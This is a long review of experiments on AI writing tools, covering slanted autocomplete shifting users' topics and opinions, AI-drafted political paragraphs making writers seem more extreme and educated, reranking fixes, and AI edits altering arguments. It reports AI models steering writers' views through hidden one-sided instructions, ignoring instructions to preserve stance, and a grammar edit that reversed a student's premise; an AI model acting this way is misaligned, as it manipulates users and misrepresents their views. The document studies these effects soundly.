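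Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session. Users weren't typing during that time, because a suggestion vanished as soon as they resumed. People writing alone also pause, so Bhat and colleagues calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds in the control group's sessions. They conclude that users spent at least the remaining 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions.

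Writers may have spent some of that time waiting, because the suggestions appeared letter by letter. An assistant that shows a whole sentence at once might save more time. The test of the time savings has 1,512 degrees of freedom, more than 1,291 sessions can provide, so it seems to have used more sessions than the paper describes.

### Which topics people wrote about

Bhat and colleagues used OpenAI models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as privacy, mental health, and contact with friends and family. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of its users' final text, and the part they had typed themselves came to 7.5 percent. The favourable assistant mostly suggested benefits such as global connections and access to news, and its users wrote more about those. Because the assistants were assigned at random,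 the differences between the groups' essays are good evidence that the suggestions influenced what people wrote about.

It is harder to tell whether suggestions also influenced the text people typed themselves. The researchers estimated the relationship in three ways, with and without the accepted text (95 percent confidence intervals in brackets).

| | Whole essay | Only text the user typed |
|---|---|---|
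| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each percentage point of its share of the suggestions | 0.64 points (0.55 to 0.72) | 0.24 points (0.17 to 0.32) |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 (4.14 to 4.72) | 1.95 (1.79 to 2.11) |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it, compared with none | 3.97 times (3.65 to 4.23) | 1.65 times (1.50 to 1.82) |

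If 20 percent of people would write about privacy without any prompting, multiplying the odds by 1.65 raises that to about 29 percent.

However, writers can also influence the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the person had just written. Suppose a woman begins her essay with her son's phone at the dinner table. The assistant suggests a sentence about distraction, but she ignores it and writes more about her son, as she had always intended. In this analysis she still counts as someone who saw a suggestion about distraction and then wrote about it. Bhat's team acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

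For a fairer test, researchers could use the same logs to count the words about addiction that each person typed, then compare everyone who had the critical assistant with everyone who wrote alone. If the assisted group typed more words about addiction, even though it had also accepted the assistant's sentences about it, the suggestions probably prompted the extra words. A lower count would be harder to interpret, because accepted sentences may have replaced ones that people would otherwise have typed.

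People with an assistant also seem to have covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers plotted every sentence on a map that places similar meanings close together. Sentences by people writing alone were spread across the whole map, while those by each assistant's users clustered on one side. But the researchers judged the range by eye and reported no measure of it, and maps of this kind can distort distances. Each assistant also had hidden instructions to argue for one side of the issue, so it was probably less likely to raise topics that favored the other. An ordinary assistant might narrow the range less.

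### Why writers felt in control

The interviewees were confident that the essays were their own. P14 said they wouldn't accept anything they disagreed with. P2 noticed that they had moved away from a neutral stance but didn't mind, since they could have taken the words back. P7 denied being influenced, pointing out that they had turned down some suggestions.

They were right that they could reject, edit or delete anything, but they did not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. Checking each sentence for agreement does not correct a one-sided selection. Suppose someone agrees with eight of the ten most common complaints about social media and eight of the ten most common points in its favour. If her assistant suggests only complaints, she can accept most of them and believe every sentence of the finished essay, yet the essay will be far more negative about social media than she is.

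Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting by the news media. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press may often fail to tell people what to think, but is very good at telling them what to think about. Communication scholars, starting with Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw in 1972, later found that the issues news organisations emphasise influence which issues the public considers important.

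In some ways autocomplete is better placed than a newspaper to influence what people think about. Its suggestions appear just when the user is looking for something to say, and nobody else sees them, whereas anyone can compare two newspapers' front pages. The topic the user chooses then appears under their name, and readers may assume the user cares about it.

The comparison goes slightly beyond the evidence. The assistants argued for a side as well as raising topics, so the experiment can't separate the two kinds of influence. The researchers also counted which topics people wrote about but did not ask how important people thought those topics were. A closer test of agenda-setting would use an assistant that keeps bringing up addiction but gives arguments on both sides.

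Bhat's team recommend using inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and putting new ideas in a sidebar, preferably with several alternatives. They did not test whether this would reduce the suggestions' influence on writers.

### Why writing something might change your mind

A person can write about addiction for five minutes without changing their view of social media, so a change of topic doesn't by itself explain why people's survey answers also shifted. Several older theories from psychology might explain it.

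The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contained new information. One participant, P16, said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. People may also have trusted the information because it sounded expert. In the 2023 experiment, only 15 percent of participants whose opinion the assistant contradicted said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that information explains the whole effect. They argue that good arguments should convince people gradually, but the essays leaned towards the assistant's side by a similar amount from the first sentence onwards. This is weak evidence, because people could accept suggested words from the start, so the essays would have leaned that way even if nobody was persuaded. The later finding that autocomplete shifted attitudes more than a list of arguments did is a better reason to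 look for an additional cause.

Irving Janis and Bert King proposed in the 1950s that people can talk themselves into an opinion. In their experiments, people who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved further towards it than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis later called this process *biased scanning*. Someone who has to make a case looks for points that support it, neglects the rest, and finds the result convincing. This is a good description of P7, who took a suggested claim and went looking for experiences to back it up. It could also explain a shift in people who accept no suggestions, if the suggestions still influence what they try to remember. But if Janis was right, people like P5 and P12, who argued against the suggestions, should have moved away from the assistant's view.

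*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash, such as "I believe this" and "I have just said the opposite". Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the idea by having Stanford students spend an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell a waiting woman that the tasks had been enjoyable. In a later, supposedly unrelated interview, the students rated their enjoyment from −5 to +5. Those who hadn't lied averaged −0.45, the $20 group −0.05, and the $1 group +1.35.

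The theory predicts this order. The discomfort depends on *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the weight of everything that clashes with the lie and *C* is the weight of everything that justifies it. If *D* is 4, a dollar that adds 1 to *C* gives a ratio of 0.8, while twenty dollars that add 12 give a ratio of 0.25. Students with a poor excuse for lying could feel better by deciding the pegs had been quite interesting. Festinger and Carlsmith also recorded the conversations to check Janis's explanation, and found that the $1 group had not argued any harder than the $20 group.

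The interviewees' sense of freedom fits this theory, because people who feel free to refuse suggestions have less of an excuse for what they write. But most of the interviewees accepted only suggestions they broadly agreed with, so they had little to feel uncomfortable about.

Daryl Bem's *self-perception* theory holds that people partly learn what they think by watching what they do. When their inner sense of an opinion is weak, they infer it from their behavior, as an outside observer would. Someone with no firm view of social media who has just written five sentences against it may conclude that they oppose it. The theory suits autocomplete better than dissonance does, because it requires only a weak opinion, without contradiction or discomfort. It is less convincing for subjects like the death penalty, on which many people already have firm views.

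Researchers once hoped to separate dissonance from self-perception by reminding people of their original opinion. A reminder should increase a shift caused by dissonance, because it makes the contradiction more obvious, and reduce a shift caused by self-perception, because it strengthens the person's inner sense of their opinion. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, showed that both predictions can be reversed. Someone committed to their original view may resist changing it, however uncomfortable they are. An observer who sees a priest, long known for opposing legal abortion, carrying a sign in favour of it may infer an especially strong change of heart, and people who observe themselves could reason the same way.

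Dissonance and self-perception theory both predict that freedom matters, since a person who had to write an essay has an excuse for it and learns little about their own views from having written it. Vaidis and colleagues tested this in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*. Across 39 laboratories, 4,898 students wrote either a neutral essay or one for a policy that students generally oppose, usually higher tuition fees. Those who felt they had a choice about arguing for the policy ended up with much the same attitudes as those who didn't. But the attitudes of people who argued for it differed from those of people who wrote the neutral essay. These results fit poorly with dissonance and self-perception, but they are roughly what biased scanning would predict.

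The dispute is still unresolved. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data, taking into account how free the students said they had felt. Students who argued for the unwelcome policy changed their attitudes only if they said they had felt very free. If the same is true of autocomplete, feeling in control could be part of why it persuades people. But these feelings weren't randomly assigned, and students who found the essay easier to write may have felt freer for that reason.

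### Mistaking someone else's answer for your own

People may also change their minds because they come to believe that they already held the view. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people at Lund University to rate 12 political proposals on a tablet. The researchers then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Someone who had opposed free homework help for all pupils, for example, now appeared to support it. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own, which psychologists call *choice blindness*.

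People rated the proposals again a few minutes later, on a 100-point scale. Where the software had altered their answers, their ratings moved about 13 points further towards the false answers than their ratings moved on proposals it had left alone. A week later the difference was still about 5 points. Both figures include altered answers that people had noticed and corrected.

Strandberg and colleagues asked half the participants only to confirm their answers, and the other half to explain them as well. Among the altered answers that people accepted, those they had explained moved almost 10 points further. This looks like biased scanning, and the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 232 people. But in the first experiment, people who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, 53 percent compared with 44. The altered answers they still accepted may therefore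 have been the ones they cared least about. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

Autocomplete differs from this set-up because users see the suggestions appear in grey and know where they came from, so they would have to lose track of the source later. This is plausible because P1 and P2 eventually began pressing the tab key before they had finished reading the sentence. Participants in the 2023 experiment also misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's, though any change of mind might have that effect.

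Choice blindness is also a reason to be cautious about the interviews. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and many then readily explained why they preferred the one they had turned down. Bhat's participants may have explained just as readily why they accepted a sentence, even if those weren't their real reasons.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

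Applied to autocomplete, the five explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | The shift should be largest when | The shift should be small when |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The arguments are new to the writer | The writer already knows them |
| Biased scanning | The writer thinks up reasons for the suggested point | The writer inserts the sentence and moves on |
| Cognitive dissonance | The writer freely says something they disagree with | The sentence fits their view, or they had no choice |
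| Self-perception | The writer freely takes a side without having a firm view | They have a firm view, or they had no choice |
| Choice blindness | The writer forgets which words the software supplied | Someone points those words out |

The existing data can't test these predictions well, because people chose which suggestions to accept and elaborate on. A better experiment would ask people for their opinions some weeks in advance and then randomly assign what they do with the suggestions. Four groups would see the same suggested sentences. The first would only read them, the second would insert them into an essay, and the third would insert them and explain each one in their own words, much as Strandberg's participants had to explain their answers. The fourth would do the same as the third but also see the software's sentences highlighted before the final survey. A control group would write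 alone.

If reading produced as large a shift as inserting and explaining, information alone could explain it. A larger shift in the third group would support biased scanning. A smaller shift in the fourth would suggest choice blindness, though highlighting might also reduce the shift by making people more suspicious of the arguments. The researchers would have to analyse everyone assigned to each group, including those who did the task badly.

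To distinguish dissonance from self-perception, researchers would also need to compare people who feel free to refuse the sentences with people who don't. Dissonance would be favoured if freedom increased the shift mostly among firm opponents, and self-perception if it did so mostly among people without a clear view. Greenwald would probably object that supporters of either theory could explain both results afterwards. He thought physiological measures might properly test dissonance, so the researchers could also record signs of stress while people insert sentences they disagree with.

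## AI drafts of political opinions and how readers see the writer

Readers judge a writer by the finished text, but the autocomplete experiments didn't measure those judgments. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 readers what they thought of the writers. The writers in this study also delegated more than the autocomplete users had. An AI system wrote a whole paragraph of political opinion for them, which they could edit before approving it.

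The researchers work at the University of Oxford, the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They first posted the paper in April 2026 and later added two experiments on how readers behave. The paper now includes five studies with 2,939 writers in total.

### Two paragraphs from the same person

The main study had 1,501 writers, all UK adults, who matched the national census on age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three political propositions, picked at random from a pool of 100 balanced between left and right. The pool included the proposition that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. The propositions were based on issues from *IssueBench* (2025), a dataset that includes 212 political issues from people's real conversations with AI models.

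For each proposition, the writer went through six steps.

1. Rate their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. List at least two reasons as bullet points.
3. Write a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. Receive a paragraph that an AI model had generated from just one of these: the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph.
5. Edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion.
6. Choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or say that they liked both equally.

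The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. Every writer received one paragraph from each model and one from each kind of input.

Another 10,017 people then rated ten paragraphs each on 29 attributes, including the writer's stance, confidence, mood, age and income. They didn't know who had written each paragraph, and nobody mentioned AI to them. About ten people rated each paragraph. The researchers compared the ratings of the paragraphs people had written themselves with the ratings of the AI paragraphs, including any edits. They left out the 16 percent of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, because an AI paragraph that its user dislikes would probably never reach a reader. Putting those cases back in made little difference.

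This design's strength is that both paragraphs give the same person's opinion on the same proposition. Outside an experiment, people who use AI may differ from people who don't, and readers might be noticing that difference.

### What people approved

Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, which is equivalent to changing about five words in 120.

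Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases and liked both equally in another 21 percent. They had already written their own, so choosing the AI version saved no work. In 52.1 percent of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it was because it reflected their opinion better.

In a third of cases the AI model received only a number, such as 80 out of 100 in favour of compulsory vaccination, and had to supply all the reasons. Even then, writers edited fewer than 30 percent of the paragraphs and preferred the AI version more than half the time. A nurse who had written about her own ward might have approved a paragraph about herd immunity. Like the people writing with autocomplete, she might have checked only whether she agreed with it.

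More editing might not have helped much. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies, and had to spend at least two minutes on each. The researchers measured style with software for telling authors apart. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style but left them closer to the AI's. Participants nevertheless thought the edited drafts represented their style just as well as what they had written alone.

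### How readers saw the writers

AI assistance changed the ratings on all 29 attributes. The main changes on 0–100 scales were these.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is hopeful | +9.1 |
| Text is relevant | +8.7 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
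| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Writer is disgusted | −3.5 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

The 4.5-point figure for extremity comes from the main analysis. Röttger and colleagues also give 4.3 points when comparing the changes with what writers said they would tolerate, and don't explain why the two figures differ.

For confidence, the paper also reports the standard deviation of the ratings, which was 24.1 points for people's own paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI ones. The change of 7.8 points is therefore an effect size (*d*) of about 0.35. The smallest changes in the table are less certain than the rest. The analysis allowed for some readers being more generous than others, but it treated ten ratings of one paragraph as if they were ratings of ten different paragraphs, which can make a small difference look more reliable than it is.

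AI assistance also changed how readers judged the writers' backgrounds. It multiplied the odds of a higher rating for education by 5.3 and for income by 4.4. If readers would have placed 30 percent of the writers above a certain level of education from their own paragraphs, an odds ratio of 5.3 raises that to about 69 percent. The odds of seeming to be a native English speaker rose by a factor of 4.1. The odds of seeming White rose by a factor of only 1.1, enough to turn 80 percent into about 81.

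A likely reason is that AI rewriting removes many of the signs readers use to recognise different kinds of people. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and found that AI rewriting strengthened language patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppressed others. It also reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21 to 50 percent.

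Readers also saw the writers as more alike. On 22 of the 29 attributes, ratings of the AI paragraphs varied less than ratings of the paragraphs people wrote themselves. Writers who had seemed unconfident in their own words (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who had seemed confident (at the 90th) gained 2.6. Part of that gap probably arose because some paragraphs were rated near the bottom after happening to get severe readers, and their AI versions went to other readers who were less severe on average. But chance differences in who read each paragraph wouldn't reduce the overall variation in ratings.

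People who are underrated because of their imperfect English might welcome this levelling, but it also makes it harder to judge writers by their writing. Röttger and colleagues point out that employers may already be growing mistrustful of written applications. They also worry that people who don't use AI would look less capable than those who do.

### Whether the AI version was closer to the truth

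The impression a writer would give without AI, which is the baseline for measuring distortion, may itself be inaccurate. Someone with firm views and little practice at writing could easily come across as unsure, and an AI draft might then show readers more accurately what that person thinks. The writers who said that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better presumably thought something like this had happened.

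The researchers compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves on the same questions, such as how confident they were. On average, AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate, though some writers may still have come across more accurately with it. Without this result, the study could be read as showing that AI helps people express themselves.

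### A number, a list of reasons or a full paragraph

The distortion depended heavily on what the writer gave the model. Across the 20 attributes with 0–100 scales, the average change, regardless of direction, was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating and 10.2 when it received bullet points. When it received the writer's full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it.

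Adding the writer's reasons to the request made almost no difference, but including the writer's own sentences cut the distortion roughly in half. Readers seem to get much of their impression of a person from the wording. A bullet point such as "too expensive" gives a model the reason but doesn't show whether the writer would have put it angrily, doubtfully or as a joke.

The lower figures are probably closer to ordinary use, because most people who ask ChatGPT for help with writing supply their own text. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) also found that editing text accounted for almost a quarter of the use of M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot. Editing may distort less than drafting, but it may also distort in different ways. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 45,000 human and AI texts with more than 270,000 AI-edited ones.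 It found that editing leaves its own traces, which vary with the model and the kind of edit, rather than simply moving human writing part of the way towards AI style.

The average change was similar across models, at 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. No two models shifted an attribute significantly in opposite directions. Röttger and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is the common cause.

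### Which changes the writers minded

Writers in the main study also rated how acceptable they would find different kinds of change, on a scale where 50 means ambivalent. They were happy for AI to make their writing seem clearer (80.8 on average), more informative (72.5) and more relevant (71.7). They didn't want it to make their political stance seem more extreme (35.0), and they generally didn't want it to change how their emotions or background came across.

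The changes people liked more tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.68), which makes their behaviour less contradictory than it first appears. Someone who dislikes a paragraph becoming 4.5 points more extreme may still accept it if the paragraph also becomes 23 points more informative, and nobody had offered these writers a more informative version that wasn't also more extreme.

They may also not have noticed. To test this, the researchers put 669 new writers through the same steps and showed most of them a pop-up notice, which they had to acknowledge once before editing and again before choosing. One group read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and another read that it tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. A third group read all four points, and a control group saw no notice.

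The notices had no reliable effect, much like the warnings about slanted autocomplete. Writers in the control group edited 23.1 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8 percent of them to their own, and the other groups' rates did not differ significantly. Each group had 154 to 185 writers, who each judged three paragraphs, so a change of five or six percentage points could have gone undetected.

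Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people prefer AI writing. But their notices told people only that AI tends to make writers sound extreme, so people still didn't know whether it had done so in the paragraph on the screen. Few people could detect a 4.5-point difference in how strangers would react by rereading their own opinion. A notice with a predicted score for each paragraph would be more useful, and the next study produced software that could calculate one.

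### Instructing the model to keep the writer's stance

The third study tested two ways to change the AI paragraphs, with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. It focused on extremity and used only bullet points as input, because the main study had found the strongest effect there. Each writer received one paragraph that a model had generated in the usual way, one from a model given an extra instruction, and one that software had selected from several candidates.

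With the usual method, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The extra 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance has a polarising effect, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. With this instruction, the effect was 6.2 points. The instruction may have caused the small reduction, but it could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

AI tools shifted the position of social media posts even when instructed not to, according to The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026). Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, asked three models to improve 300 personal stories, with and without a request to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone. With the request, the models changed the style 32 percent less, but mostly in the same direction. The request did more to stop them from adding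 things, such as dramatic emphasis, than from removing things, such as contractions and the word "I".

If the same is true of political paragraphs, an instruction would do little to preserve the "I think" and "probably" that make an opinion sound moderate. A model given only bullet points has no original paragraph to work from, so it has to guess how strongly the person would have written.

### Choosing the least distorted of ten drafts

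The remaining method, *reranking*, replaces that guess with a prediction from data. It uses reward models, which here predict readers' ratings of a writer's stance instead of ratings of quality.

1. The researchers trained one reward model on the paragraphs and ratings from the main study. Given a new paragraph, it predicts where readers would place the writer between 0 (firmly against the proposition) and 100 (firmly in favour).
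2. They trained a second on the writers' bullet points. Given a new list of bullet points, it predicts where readers would have placed the writer if the writer had turned them into a paragraph alone.
3. When a new writer submitted bullet points, the AI model generated ten candidate paragraphs, in two sets of five.
4. The software calculated how far each candidate was from the neutral midpoint of 50, and subtracted the distance predicted for the writer's own paragraph. A positive result means that the candidate is too extreme, and a negative one that it is too moderate.
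5. It multiplied the size of that difference by 0.688 for candidates that were too extreme and by 0.448 for the rest, and gave the writer the candidate with the lowest score.

The two weights come from the main study, in which more writers objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. Suppose the software predicts that a writer's own paragraph would be rated 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint. A candidate at 75 is 5 points too extreme and scores 3.44. A candidate at 63 is 7 points too moderate and scores 3.14. Lower scores are better, so the software picks the candidate at 63 even though it is further from 70. The formula ignores which side a paragraph argues for, so one at 30, also 20 points from the midpoint, would score a perfect zero, though a model working from the writer's own reasons is unlikely to produce it.

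Reranking cut the polarising effect by 54.6 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4, even though the reward models' predictions were quite rough. On paragraphs held back for testing, the first model was off by about 6 points on average and the second by about 9, so their errors were about as large as the distortion the models were meant to correct. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel across many paragraphs, but an individual writer has less reason to rely on the result.

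The writers preferred 48.8 percent of the reranked paragraphs to their own, compared with 58.9 percent of those from the usual method. Some writers will have liked both versions equally, so the reranked paragraphs may still have been more popular than the writers' own. But a company that used reranking would have to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in how often customers prefer its paragraphs to their own, in return for a benefit that those customers can't easily see.

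### Why clear writing also looks extreme

Reranking targeted only extremity, but it also weakened changes that writers wanted. The gain in apparent confidence shrank by 27.3 percent, in clarity by 26.9 percent and in apparent knowledge by 16.7 percent.

Readers form all these impressions from the same words. "Rents are out of control and the government should cap them" is easier to follow than "I think a cap on rents might help, though I'm not sure what it would do to the supply of flats," and its author sounds surer of the facts and more extreme. A program that looks for the less extreme statement will pick the second, which is also less clear and less confident.

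The ratings fit this explanation. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and, to a lesser degree, more knowledgeable (0.28). The more closely an attribute was tied to extremity, the more reranking reduced the change in it (a correlation of 0.72 across the attributes).

Röttger and colleagues think writers probably liked the reranked paragraphs less because they had lost clarity and confidence, and that the conflict may be hard to resolve completely. It may be somewhat easier to resolve than they suggest, because reranking can only choose from what a model has already written, and in those drafts the clear paragraphs tended to be the extreme ones. People can state a moderate view clearly: "I'm slightly in favour of a rent cap, and I'd drop the idea if it stopped new building." Software that scored drafts for clarity as well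 as stance, or a model trained to write such sentences, might keep more of what writers like.

How the candidates were generated could also have contributed to the drop in preference. For reranking, the model wrote paragraphs in sets of five, and these may have been slightly worse than a paragraph written in the usual way. Comparing the selected paragraph with a random pick from the same ten candidates would show how much of the drop came from the selection.

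### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether readers also behave differently towards people who write with AI. In the first, 802 readers played a trust game. In each round, the reader saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of the money to pass on to the author. The researchers told readers that the author would get three times that amount and could then send some back, so readers risked what they passed on in the hope of a larger return. In reality, no author made a decision, and every reader got back one and a half times what they had passed on.

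In the other study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. As a control, each reader also saw one paragraph on an unrelated subject, such as coral reefs or lighthouses.

Both studies used pairs of paragraphs from the main study, each pair by the same writer on the same proposition. The researchers chose the 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions least and the 200 in which it had changed them most.

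| Advantage of AI paragraphs over the writers' own | Low-distortion pairs | High-distortion pairs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money passed to the author, out of 20p | 0.58p | 2.49p | 1.56p |
| Extra movement towards the paragraph's side, in points out of 100 | None detected | 2.87 | 1.41 |

Most pairs fell between the two extremes and weren't in either study, so the combined figures aren't estimates for a typical paragraph. The persuasion figures measure how much more persuasive the AI paragraphs were than the human ones, not the full effect of reading an AI paragraph.

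The extra trust and persuasion grew with distortion, and Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that the changed impressions cause them. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign how much distortion each pair had. AI had changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the pairs with the most distortion probably include many good AI paragraphs matched with poor human ones. Readers would trust a good paragraph more than a poor one whoever wrote it.

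The measure of distortion also averages 20 attributes, and the largest change by far was in how informative the text seemed. The extra information may have persuaded readers, while the more extreme tone had no effect or even put them off. Researchers could help separate these causes by using reranking to produce versions of one paragraph that differ mainly in how extreme they seem, then randomly assigning readers to them.

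These results matter in practice whatever their cause. When a person lets AI write a paragraph, readers who don't know AI was involved trust that person more, and are influenced slightly more, than if the person had written it alone.

### Low stakes, British participants and 2025 models

As in the autocomplete experiments, the writers were paid volunteers with little at stake, and a computer had picked their topics. The readers had only a single paragraph from a stranger, while in everyday life people often know the writer. Readers who suspected AI might also have given the writer less credit for polished prose.

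All the participants lived in the UK and all the paragraphs were about politics, so the effects may differ in size in other countries or other kinds of writing. The three models date from 2025. Van Nuenen tested models from March 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and found that they all still pushed people's stories in the same direction, towards longer words and fewer uses of "I". That study measured the text and not readers' impressions, but it gives little reason to expect that newer models have fixed the problem.

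The direction of the change in opinion may vary more than whether a change occurs. Röttger's writers came across as more extreme, but Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that extensive use of AI led to nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side.

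## AI editing that changes the argument

Abdulhai and colleagues studied whether AI changes what a text argues as well as how it sounds. The essays that took no side come from their experiment asking 100 Americans whether money leads to happiness. They also compared human and AI revisions of student essays, and human and AI reviews of scientific papers.

### Essays about money and happiness

The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with a chat window running GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it to generate less than 40 percent of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write anything. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

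GPT-4o then classified the essays as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 40 percent of the essays by people who wrote alone had been neutral, about 68 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been.

This comparison isn't randomized, because the 27 heavy users chose to rely on the model. Someone with no strong opinion about money has more reason to ask a chatbot for an essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The fair comparison is between all 55 people who had the chatbot and all 45 who didn't. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the increase would be about 34 percent, which could easily be due to chance with so few people.

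The researchers conclude that the neutral essays failed to convey the writers' actual opinions, but they can't know this because they didn't separately ask participants what they thought about money and happiness. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but were about as satisfied as the control group.

### Revising the same essay with and without AI

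The second study avoids the selection problem because people and models revised the same texts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on the wording and argument of each draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' own revisions show how each essay changed without AI.

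To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used *sentence embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, which act as coordinates. Developers train the model to place texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers reduced these coordinates to a two-dimensional map and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. A longer arrow means a larger change. If all the arrows point the same way, the editor is shifting the meaning of every essay in a similar way.

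The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer and nearly parallel, regardless of company, and they ended in a part of the map where no student's essay had been.

The researchers also tried narrower instructions. The edits they call minimal still produced large shifts, but the instruction for these edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which doesn't ask for minimal edits.

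Asking a model to "revise this essay for grammar" is a better test. Without expert comments, Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted the essays by only 0.04 and 0.05 when given this instruction, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 when rewriting. Adding the comments roughly tripled the shift from grammar edits, as measured with a second embedding model. The comments dealt with claims and evidence, so they conflicted with the request to correct grammar, and the models seem to have followed both. Someone who pastes in an essay and asks only for grammar help is closer to the condition without comments, where the shifts were small.

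The exact request also matters when a model edits peer reviews. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that a model polishing a review could add new content if the reviewer didn't explicitly tell it to preserve the original, or if the reviewer also uploaded the paper under review.

### A correction that reversed a premise

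A text can stay in almost the same place on such a map even when an edit reverses part of its argument. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so the country was "perhaps" not ready for them. In Claude's grammar edit, "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready" until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to "truly reap their advantages".

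The student's premise is that the benefits are no greater than the drawbacks, which is a reason to wait. In the edited version, the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits, which is a reason to go ahead, so the conclusion no longer follows. Claude may have accidentally reversed the terms when replacing the informal words "perks" and "cons". It also deleted "perhaps", which makes the student sound more certain. The new ending presents the advantages as real and the obstacles as temporary. A reader would probably think the writer supports self-driving cars and wants a better plan.

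Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example. They say that conclusions changed frequently, but they give no count. Counting the changes with embeddings would be hard because the two versions use similar words about the same subject.

Even a one-word edit can change whether a statement is true. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit makes a true statement false. An author who compares the two versions can easily spot the change, but it is harder to spot when the editor also rewrites the rest of the passage to match.

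### More neutral or more extreme

The neutral essays seem to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI made writers come across as more extreme, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the user typed, possibly just the question |
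| Subject | Political propositions | Whether money leads to happiness |
| Who judged the text | Human readers, on scales from 0 to 100 | GPT-4o, as for, against or neutral |
| What the researchers compared | Two paragraphs by the same person | Heavy users and other people who wrote alone |

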